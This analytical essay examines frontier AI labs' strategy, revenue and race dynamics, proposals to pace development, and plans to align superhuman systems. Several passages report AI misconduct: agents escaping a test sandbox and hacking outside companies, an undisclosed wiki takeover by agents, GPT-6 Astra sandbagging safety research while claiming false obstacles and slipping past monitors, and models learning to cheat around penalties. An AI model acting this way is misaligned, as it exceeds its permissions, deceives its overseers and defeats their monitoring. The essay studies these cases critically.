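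The longer forecasts come from a presentation OpenAI prepared in July for a computing deal. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) compares these forecasts with earlier ones. OpenAI expected to spend about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, up from the $600 billion it gave investors in February, though the two categories may not be identical. It expected to burn $278 billion over the period, less than the $305 billion it projected in May, partly because partners would finance much of the building. The plan also assumed revenue would reach $350 billion in 2030, nearly ten times the roughly $36 billion expected for 2026.

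### OpenAI's products

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022 as a research preview. It then added subscriptions for consumers and workplaces, paid access for developers, video generation, shopping and advertising. Friar defends shopping and advertising by arguing that people come to ChatGPT to decide what to buy and where to go, so clearly labelled offers are useful to them. That argument could justify nearly any consumer product, and it is connected to automating research only through the revenue.

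In December 2025, Altman told OpenAI staff to postpone work on advertising and on shopping and health agents, and to concentrate on ChatGPT. The Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future* (2026) reports that OpenAI shut down or delayed several initiatives early in 2026 and put its effort into Codex. By the end of April it had discontinued Sora, its video generator, according to Dautovic's *OpenAI Misses Revenue and User Targets as IPO Pressure Builds* (2026).

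Sora was the most telling of these because OpenAI had presented it in 2024 as a step towards simulating the physical world, which made it a research direction as well as a product. It may also have been expensive. Epoch AI's estimates for training one version, Sora Turbo, range from a tenth of its lowest estimate for GPT-4o to twice its highest. OpenAI gave up something valuable to pursue a narrower aim when it closed Sora, but it delayed advertising by only weeks. Advertising now brings in about $3 billion a year, which is roughly $2.50 for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users and a small fraction of the expected cash burn.

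Codex serves the research aim most directly, since OpenAI's researchers use the product its customers buy, and it also earns money. Greg Brockman said in the autumn that enterprise business had doubled, driving the third quarter's growth. Ryan reports in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* that businesses now supply most of the company's revenue, up from 30 percent in earlier periods.

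Dots, the personal agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026, are harder to classify. They can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative through accounts the user connects, and OpenAI opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on December 2, according to Fortune. Friar had written in January that the next phase would be agents that run continuously and act across tools, so OpenAI planned for them. They fit its goal of a personal AGI for everyone, but the company ranks that goal well below automating research. Meta offers a similar agent, Muse. Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half. Meta has called personal superintelligence its purpose since 2025, so Muse turns its stated aim into a product.

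On December 3 Brockman sent staff a memo that gave OpenAI another north star, "time-discounted revenue", in which a dollar counts for less the later it arrives. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* that the memo told staff to weigh a project's effect on revenue before starting it and to plan around six months instead of two years. OpenAI hasn't published its discount rate, but at 30 percent a year, a dollar expected in two years would count for 59 cents.

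OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher, March 2028, was then fifteen months away, well past the memo's horizon. But Brockman exempted some long-term bets, such as drug development, and promised to keep investing at the frontier of reasoning models. He also called revenue the most important *business* metric, so the rule may not apply to the research organisation. However, in the longer extracts in Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*, he writes that greater efficiency lets OpenAI "put compute to revenue-generating purposes". A company that put research first might have given the spare compute to research.

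Product schedules have probably limited OpenAI's research before. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. A larger run would have taken longer, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose not to wait because of market pressure. Developing GPT-5 probably still took more compute in total, including experiments, than developing GPT-4.5.

### Anthropic's products

Anthropic sold mainly to businesses while OpenAI was building for the mass market, and most of Anthropic's growth has come from companies that use Claude to write software and do office work. Most of its revenue depends on how much customers use its products, an approach it calls "pay-for-intelligence". Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September, up from about 950 a year earlier. Relying on large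 customers is also a weakness, because five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and Anthropic warns that large customers could reduce their spending or leave.

Claude Code plays the same role for Anthropic as Codex does for OpenAI, and Anthropic's own engineers rely on it heavily. Anthropic reached this arrangement earlier and more directly, so less in its record looks like displacement. One drawback is that the programme and the business are now hard to separate. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus as making "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, the core business plan, and as a warning to investors that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Since Amodei has left open whether companies should pursue recursive self-improvement at all, an investor who bought shares because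 of the prospectus could be disappointed.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary over safety and wrote, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise carries some weight because public shareholders can't outvote the company's seven co-founders, who together hold a share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote. But voting control doesn't remove financial pressure. If Anthropic held back a model for a year, it would still owe most of what it had agreed to pay for compute. Its reserves would cover a pause of that length, but each new contract makes the next pause more expensive.

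### A wager or a business

In *What if AI succeeds but OpenAI fails?* (Smith, 2026), published in January, the economics writer Noah Smith describes raising ordinary business worries with current and former OpenAI staff, such as high running costs and products that customers can easily swap for a rival's. They replied that none of it mattered because OpenAI would reach AGI first. Smith called this "Pascal's Wager" rather than a business model.

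Blaise Pascal argued that one should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. In the AI version, the first lab to build a superintelligence wins everything, even if it is only a day ahead. Smith objects that this requires very strong assumptions about how suddenly such a system would arrive and what it could do. The argument is also a poor guide to strategy, because if the prize is unlimited, any chance of winning it justifies any expense. A company can't use it to decide which products to close or when it has signed for too much compute. Smith heard the argument from individual staff and hoped that OpenAI's leaders weren't relying on it.

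A few months later, Semafor replied to similar worries that current revenue was a poor guide to OpenAI's prospects because most of its nearly one billion users pay nothing. It was right that revenue could grow quickly, since OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from about $25 billion then to about $50 billion by the end of September. But the growth came largely from businesses, so it doesn't show that the free users will ever bring in much revenue.

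The companies' main reply is that products pay for research, which is nearly true of Anthropic but still a forecast for OpenAI. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic had about $13.9 billion left after the cost of serving its customers, more than twice its estimated compute bill for training, research and internal use. Salaries, partner fees and other costs slightly exceeded the remainder. In 2024 OpenAI had about $1.9 billion left on the same basis, from $3.7 billion of revenue, and its R&D compute cost $5 billion. It has gained far more customers since, but it is expected to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, so investors are still paying for much of the research.

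Products can also supply data and feedback, but this benefit is uneven. Both companies' standard terms have excluded training on business customers' data unless the customer agrees, so the highest-paying customers may contribute the least training data. Coding tools are a partial exception, because the labs' own staff use them all day and see where they fail. OpenAI can learn from Dots how agents behave when people trust them with an inbox and a credit card. That helps with keeping agents under control, but much less with teaching them to choose good experiments.

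## Whether the race sets the direction

The leading labs justify their largest choices by their position relative to one another. Pachocki defends both scaling and automated research as OpenAI's only way to stay at the frontier, Kavukcuoglu calls being there "priority zero" for Google DeepMind, and Anthropic wants to lead so that its example influences others.

Staying at the frontier may be what Rumelt calls a guiding policy. A company that has fallen behind can do little to shape powerful AI, so each lab makes sure it keeps up, and its decisions about chips, staff and products follow from that. A race can supply a good strategy, as it did for Nvidia in the 1990s.

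The less flattering reading is that the race has taken the place of a goal. Nvidia knew that if it won, it would get its rivals' customers. No frontier lab has said what winning would mean, so being at the frontier just means keeping up with the other labs, and what that takes depends on what they do.

Labs would behave differently under these readings. If a lab's position is a means to something else, we should expect the lab to give up part of it sometimes, when the larger purpose requires it. If the position is the goal, the lab will slow down only when an accident or a regulator forces it to, or when it would lose little by slowing down.

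### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a race affects the precautions AI developers take. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ finishes first. Its AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

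A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is enmity. At $e = 1$, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. The parameter $\mu$ is how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When $\mu$ is small, a team can overtake almost any rival by dropping its precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. Take two teams with $e = 1$ and $\mu = 1$, neither of which knows how capable it or its rival is. Suppose both choose the same $s$, and one of them considers cutting it by a small amount $\varepsilon$. Its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $se$ more to it than losing. On the other hand, it would have won half the time anyway, and each of those wins is now less safe by $\varepsilon$. With $n$ teams the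 cost is $\varepsilon/n$. The temptation to cut disappears when the gain equals the cost:

$$\frac{\varepsilon s e}{\mu} = \frac{\varepsilon}{n} \quad\text{so}\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en} = \frac{1}{1 \times 2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The winner therefore causes a disaster half the time, and each team succeeds in only a quarter of races. If both had taken every precaution, each would have succeeded in half.

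Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities raises the risk. If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger one always wins, but its lead limits how safe it can be. At $e = 1$ its safety level equals its lead, because a rival that dropped every precaution could then only tie. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average, so the average safety level is one third and the risk rises to two thirds. The risk is also two thirds if each team knows only its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak gambles by cutting precautions.

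Putting other values into the paper's formulas gives these risks of disaster:

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, $e = 1$, $\mu = 1$ | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, otherwise the same | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, half the enmity ($e = 0.5$) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, skill counts double ($\mu = 2$) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

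More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot, because a larger field then makes it less likely that a weak, reckless team comes first. Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging projects, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims.

The percentages are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications in their model, such as equal enmity between all teams and a jump straight to the equilibrium. I think a more serious one is the assumption that safety only ever slows a team down. Amodei disputes this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), saying that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then "almost without fail" take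 more interest in the practice. Pachocki also gives examples of safety work helping developers, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique for aligning models that was also key to making the first AI assistants usable.

Even a selfish lab would take such precautions, so no race would eliminate them. The model still applies to precautions that mainly protect outsiders, such as holding back a training run. OpenAI, for instance, estimates that its new system for monitoring models uses compute equal to about 20 percent of the inference compute it monitors.

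The race in the model also ends only once, in either success or disaster. A real lab can have an accident that does limited harm, and it and its rivals can then change how careful they are.

### The summer of 2026

In July OpenAI's agents escaped a locked testing environment and broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to do better on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21 and paused some of its training.

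A week later, employees of the frontier companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,324 signatures by the time Willison described it. The signers say that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the American government to help develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research, but they do not yet ask anyone to slow down.

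Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces an early count of the signers, which estimated each company's staff size from LinkedIn. About 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's AI staff. These shares are small, but the signers included Amodei, Pachocki, Kaplan and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording. xAI was notably absent.

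Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted a slowdown but complained that "emerging risks" in the text could mean either today's escapes from test environments or the replacement of humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is deliberately ambiguous but thinks that was the right choice, since it let people with different fears sign.

The letter is good evidence that competition sets the speed of development, because it comes from people who would know. It is weaker evidence that competition sets the direction, since a lab could hurry towards a goal it had chosen for other reasons. Pachocki's explanation is more relevant to direction, because he gives the race as the reason for choosing automated research.

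Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, drew a harsher conclusion and resigned. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, credits the resignation with making safety concerns mainstream. Coxon's experience at both companies gives his view some weight. But more than 500 Anthropic employees signed the letter and stayed, and many of them presumably think the company does more good inside the race than outside it.

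On September 6 Pachocki published "An Alien Mind". He believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. He also commits OpenAI to unilaterally holding off on further scaling "as needed". This promise fits the first reading of the race, since a lab that cared only about its position wouldn't make it, although OpenAI decides when the need arises.

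### Amodei's plan and the replies

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" six days later. He had thought the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense, because people could learn little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of the time. He had since changed his mind about the pace because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned swarm of agents would do. He feared that a more capable swarm could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within 6 to 12 months.

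Amodei proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
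3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step is the most practical. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that the evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops. Amodei compares them with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In the race model, information about a rival's capability raises the risk, but evaluators would tell everyone how safe the rival is. Labs already publish plenty about capability and much less that lets outsiders check safety. Armstrong and colleagues recommend an agreement as the way out of the equilibrium, and evaluators would make one enforceable.

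China is the hardest part of the plan. Amodei opposes American companies slowing down on their own while Chinese labs advance freely. He wants tighter controls on chips and stronger protection against model theft, to widen the American lead over the next three to five years and leave room to negotiate. The race model partly supports this, because a leader with a bigger lead can do more on safety without falling behind. But a lead over China wouldn't ease the race between Anthropic and OpenAI, and the companies might use the extra room to go faster.

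Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI too. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also expressed support, although Hassabis no longer ran Google DeepMind by then. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and keep the country out of global governance.

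The American government later shifted its position slightly. Amodei's second essay notes that the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and that its Accord on Super Intelligence advocates steps such as embedding evaluators across the industry.

### Two statements on November 30

Amodei's second essay is more open than the first about the conflict in Anthropic's position. He writes that the company can do more to make others improve when it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first.

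He asks for legislation based on five principles. Companies would assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before selling it. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models and could block dangerous ones. The law would require embedded evaluators. The fourth principle is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the fifth would stop companies from training or deploying models above set capability levels without matching safeguards.

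The speed limit is the most original part. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days, which the regulator could extend, before a company could use a much more capable model to improve the next one. The wait would give people time to study the new model. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself, but will still use new models for safety and security research during that time.

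Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and Amodei says it will wait longer if needed. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, and is moving more than 100 others.

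Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, finds this pitifully small. He had compared Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow a car from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After the second essay, he decided in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison. He imagines six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. Under Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait, the six delays would total only 12 weeks, too little to be useful. Under the proposed law's wait of 60 to 90 days, they would total 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra year or two that Amodei thought could greatly reduce the risk.

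OpenAI published its own statement the same day, in which Altman and Brockman call for limits on how far superintelligence gets ahead of people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again in September, at a "real competitive cost", and was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. UA.News observes that, unlike Amodei, OpenAI doesn't explain what role government would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

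OpenAI also decided to keep publishing its perplexity figures, and it proposes using them to set the limits. In the race model, this kind of information is dangerous without an agreement, but rivals that have agreed to limits need a common measure to know when one applies.

### What slowed down

OpenAI has published the most detailed evidence about a real slowdown. After the July attack, it shut down the system that ran its training environments and restored it with tighter controls. It paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and RL compute fell sharply. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), OpenAI reported great cost and delay to its frontier research. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold.

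On August 7, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra models might have critical hacking abilities, and it confined them to more secure research environments. Over the following week, RL compute for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. RL compute for other model classes rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the drop.

These numbers imply how large each part was. If Astra-class models had $A$ units of compute and the others had $B$, then

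$$0.172\,B \approx 0.85 \times 0.592\,A \quad\text{so}\quad B \approx 2.9\,A$$

Astra-class work was therefore only about a quarter of the total before the new restrictions, and the total fell by around 2 percent. OpenAI concludes that compute stays valuable under new controls and will be used for other research, and that discussions of pacing should cover how it is used.

The restrictions still made sense despite the substitution, because they were meant to keep a dangerous model in a secure place, and work on weaker models is less dangerous. But researchers can learn a lot about training from weaker models and apply it to stronger ones later, so the chips freed from Astra may still have brought the next frontier model closer. The data cover one week at one company, and nobody has published comparable figures for Anthropic's delay. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's smaller-scale research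 continues and will make up for part of the lost time.

Even a complete six-week stop would have a limited effect. METR found that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. If all progress stopped for six weeks and then resumed at double speed for six more, the company would make as much progress in those twelve weeks as it did in twelve weeks before the speedup. The real delay affects only pretraining, so it slows progress less than a complete stop would.

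Customers saw no slowdown in the autumn. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after it had confined the Astra models. Kahn notes that GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated a critical cybersecurity risk. Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October. In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* says Anthropic and OpenAI defended the continued releases by saying they meant to slow the work, not stop it.

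Release dates are a poor measure of a slowdown that has just begun, because a model released in November reflects decisions made months earlier. Any effect of Anthropic's delay should show up in 2027. Still, the companies chose to slow the stage furthest from customers, where a delay costs the least revenue in the short term. Anthropic's shares rose 5 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay. One day's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently didn't see the delay as a serious loss.

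### Whether companies can pace themselves

A company that paces itself sets its own limit and judges whether it has kept to it. Outsiders often learn about a failure only if the company tells them. Kahn reports that, days before Pachocki's essay, evidence emerged that a different swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that OpenAI hadn't disclosed it. This makes promises to slow down hard to trust, even when they are sincere.

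A joint slowdown may break competition law, since companies would be agreeing with their competitors to hold back products. Amodei says some forms of coordination need government support for this reason. A joint slowdown also invites suspicion about motives. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of regulatory capture, meaning that a leading company shapes the rules to protect itself from competitors. The accusation gained force in October 2026, when a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked. One of its lobbyists then promised to revise the draft, including how far it would override state laws. The economist Alex Tabarrok disputes the accusation because he thinks capture normally happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the whole country is arguing about AI.

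In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz raises an objection that would hold even if everyone were sincere. He argues that Anthropic races towards superintelligence so that it can lead a race to better safety practices, and so draws others into both races. If even the best available practices are inadequate, as he believes, the safety gains don't justify drawing others into the race to superintelligence. Amodei concedes that Anthropic could influence its rivals to some extent from second place, which weakens his case for trying to be first.

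The argument for voluntary pacing is that nothing else is available yet. Passing laws takes time, and Amodei's essays give regulators something concrete to copy. The best example so far is access for evaluators. Anthropic committed to it unilaterally, Altman followed soon afterwards, and a government that had just rejected a slowdown went on to advocate something similar. Amodei says safety practices spread this way, but giving evaluators access burdens a company far less than a delay does, and no rival is known to have matched the six-week delay.

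Voluntary steps also show which arguments against a law are wrong. A company can't easily claim that a waiting period would ruin it after a competitor has gone through one. Even a 14-day wait is useful evidence, provided that Anthropic reports honestly how it used its chips during that time.

### What winning would mean

Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins, without saying what the prize is. Some researchers think the first lab to reach recursive self-improvement will keep widening its lead over the others, which would give the race a finish line. But Amodei now wants a law to stop companies from reaching that point, and OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to do so safely. Neither can consistently treat full self-improvement as the prize, though either might fear that a rival does.

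OpenAI has come closest to rejecting the idea of a winner. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes its preference for an ecosystem where many companies succeed, "rather than a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner". In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman add that competition drives progress, gives people choice and prevents a concentration of power. This gives OpenAI a reason to want several strong labs, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI must be among the first of them. Its charter even allows for it not to be, since it promises to help a rival in some circumstances.

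Amodei defines winning more fully. For countries, it means that democracies stay far enough ahead to negotiate from strength. For Anthropic, it means that other companies adopt its safety practices. An outsider could check whether they have, and this goal gives Anthropic a reason to trade some of its lead for influence. Anthropic has done so, but has given up only a modest amount so far.

Google DeepMind fits the second reading best. If being at the frontier is priority zero, no other goal ranks high enough to justify falling behind. OpenAI is harder to classify. It has stopped important training runs twice, but the first stop followed an attack by its own agents, and Pachocki still defends its research direction as something it must accept to stay in front.

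Anthropic faces a clearer test in January, when it must decide whether its security and alignment are good enough to begin pretraining. Its rivals will have had two more months to catch up or move ahead, and it will be paying for chips it could be using. If the security and alignment work isn't finished and Anthropic waits, it will have put its purpose ahead of its competitive position without an accident forcing it to.

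## Whether there is a plan for superhuman systems

A lab that builds a system more capable than its own staff will have to keep it under control and decide what it is for. Critics say the leading labs know how to build such a system but don't know what to do once they have it.

In December 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz criticized the labs' approach to superintelligence with the slogan "The Plan is No Plan". He expects very strong pressure to hand the important decisions to a superintelligence once one exists. People now call the willingness to do so "handoverism". He argues that most lab leaders know it is unpopular, but that every alternative he has seen, apart from not building superintelligence at all, is worse or too unstable to last. Since the labs are trying to build it, he says, they fall back on vague talk of democracy and hope that people and wiser AIs will work out the rest. In *AI #197*,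 he adds that anyone without a good plan even for an aligned superintelligence shouldn't be trying to build one.

This is an argument by elimination, so one good alternative would defeat it. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz asks any AI company with a better plan to tell him. His own preference needs a plan too, because somebody would have to stop every lab in every country. But unlike the labs' course, it doesn't require anyone to solve alignment first.

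### What the AI Safety Index looked for

Mowshowitz's argument applies even if a lab can control what it builds. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) examines whether the companies have a plan for control. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, mostly from public documents. Five of the companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, then gave the companies letter grades in six areas against fixed standards, and the institute averaged the grades.

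Existential safety was the weakest area. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ and Google DeepMind a D. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral failed. Kulp (2025) reported similar results for the previous edition in *It's 'kind of jarring'*.

The institute set out what a company's plan should contain:

- Control: a detailed research agenda that is highly likely to solve alignment soon, a way to detect misaligned systems and stop them escaping, and a procedure for responding to serious warning signs.
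- The transition: clear criteria for halting development or release, and a schedule for building defences against hackers backed by states.
- Afterwards: a description of how the company or society would govern the system, how to prevent insiders from using it to seize political power, and how to share the benefits if AI replaces most workers.

The institute did not count advice to governments in its assessment. It found no explicit strategy for control or alignment at any of the top three companies, and none of the nine had published a numerical limit on the risk of losing control. The top three avoided failing the assessment because of their research. Between 2023 and May 2026, Anthropic published 46 papers relevant to extreme risks, Google DeepMind 40 and OpenAI 28, while Meta published 9, Alibaba 4 and the others none.

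The standard requires an agenda that is highly likely to solve a problem nobody has solved, so an honest lab could hardly get an A. The reviewers also had to rely largely on what companies disclose, and Z.ai told the institute that it had an unpublished internal strategy. The grades therefore show that no company has published a convincing plan, but a company could still have one.

The institute's comparison of old and new safety policies is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on the reviewers' standards. All four companies below had weakened their promises to stop.

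| Company | Earlier promise | Promise in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause scaling whenever its safety procedures fall behind its models | Delay as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| OpenAI | Release only models whose remaining risk is "medium" or lower | Halt development of a "critical" model until it has specified safeguards, but perhaps relax requirements if a rival releases a risky system without them |
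| Google DeepMind | Put development or release on hold if safeguards fall short | No commitment to stop |
| Meta | Stop development at the "critical" level | "Develop with mitigations" |

Anthropic argues that the danger depends on several developers, so strict limits on one of them could be counterproductive. Since June, Anthropic and OpenAI have both delayed training when their policies didn't require it, but a rival deciding whether to slow down can't rely on such voluntary delays.

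### What the labs propose

The labs describe an approach in scattered documents. Pachocki gives the fullest recent account of how a lab tries to align its models. He distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether a model tries to do what it is asked, from value alignment, which is whether it acts on good principles in situations its training didn't cover. OpenAI uses two main methods, which it keeps refining. In one, a second AI scores the model's behaviour against written principles during reinforcement learning. The other works through the pretraining data, for instance by adding text that encourages good behaviour.

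Google DeepMind's safety team published a technical report in April 2025 that plans for the possibility that alignment fails. It combines training the model to behave well with security measures that should contain the model if it doesn't. Before release, developers would have to argue either that the model can't cause severe harm or that their controls would catch any attempt. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, made a similar proposal the same year in "Putting up Bumpers", which recommends many overlapping tests so that if one misses a fault, another will probably catch it.

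None of this tells a lab how to align a system that its researchers can't understand. For that, the labs expect to use AI. Pachocki wants OpenAI's automated researcher to work on alignment, and Anthropic is already testing Claude on such problems. Put together, the labs' proposals amount to this argument:

1. Present methods align current models well enough for them to work as research assistants.
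2. These assistants can find ways to align the next, more capable generation.
3. People, with the help of monitoring, can tell when the assistants' work is wrong or deliberately poor.
4. If a generation fails its tests, the lab will stop until it has fixed the problem.

If all four hold each time, each generation can safely help to align the next, even when the models are smarter than any person.

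OpenAI has tried to automate alignment research before. In July 2023 it formed a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, and it promised the team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised compute. The present programme is less likely to be denied compute, because OpenAI also wants an automated researcher for building better models. But the same agents can do both alignment research and model development, and OpenAI hasn't said how it will divide their time.

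### Trusting AI to align its successor

The third premise is the weakest. Suppose each new generation has a chance $q$ of being seriously misaligned, and the lab's checks catch the problem with probability $d$. Over $n$ generations, the chance that at least one misaligned model gets through is

$$1 - \bigl(1 - q(1-d)\bigr)^n$$

If $q$ is 20 percent and the checks catch 90 percent of cases, the risk over six generations is about 11 percent. If they catch only half, it is about 47 percent. The inputs are invented, and the formula treats the generations as independent, which probably makes it too optimistic, since a misaligned model that got through would help to align its successor.

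Leike defended the approach in 2022 by arguing that people can check research much more easily than they can produce it. That is true of some alignment work, such as Anthropic's experiment with Claude agents, where people could read the result off a score. It is much less true of a claim that a future model won't deceive anyone once it is able to. A reviewer who can't test that claim has to judge the reasoning behind it, which may come from a system smarter than the reviewer.

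Pachocki's own account gives reasons to doubt the methods. The success of rewarding good behaviour depends on how many situations the training covers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face kept to a rule against manipulating people but broke other rules they had been taught elsewhere. The pretraining method can fail when later training sets very hard objectives, because the model learns to distort its good-sounding reasoning to meet them. Pachocki also says researchers have no satisfactory theory of how models generalize and are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. OpenAI would therefore rely on stronger models for the theory it needs to decide whether stronger models are safe. That is why he believes no lab can responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

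Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, thinks the training itself is the problem. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), based on his Hinton Lectures, he argues that present methods produce models that pursue high scores. When developers penalize cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks none of the proposed fixes can be relied on yet, and his personal judgement is that building AI as fast and easily as possible would carry about an even chance of an AI takeover. Christiano speaks only for himself, but he sits on the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI, so he probably knows the company's methods better than most critics.

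In November, OpenAI published the most direct test of whether AI does honest alignment research, "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks". Staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra giving up on solutions that worked and claiming obstacles that didn't exist. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks and changed only the stated purpose. Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items when told the purpose was safety research and about 16 percent when told it was improving capabilities. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did about equally well on both.

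Astra apparently wasn't trying to sabotage its successor. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and some of the tasks were unpleasant, such as teaching a model to evade monitors. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases, but Astra didn't refuse openly, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed what it was doing. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI hasn't found the exact cause. To the lab's credit, people caught the problem by noticing odd behaviour and running a controlled comparison. That will be harder when agents do most of the work and few people read it.

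### Monitoring gets harder

OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading their chains of thought. It has tried not to train the chain of thought directly, so that models have no incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki says this monitoring is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing it out.

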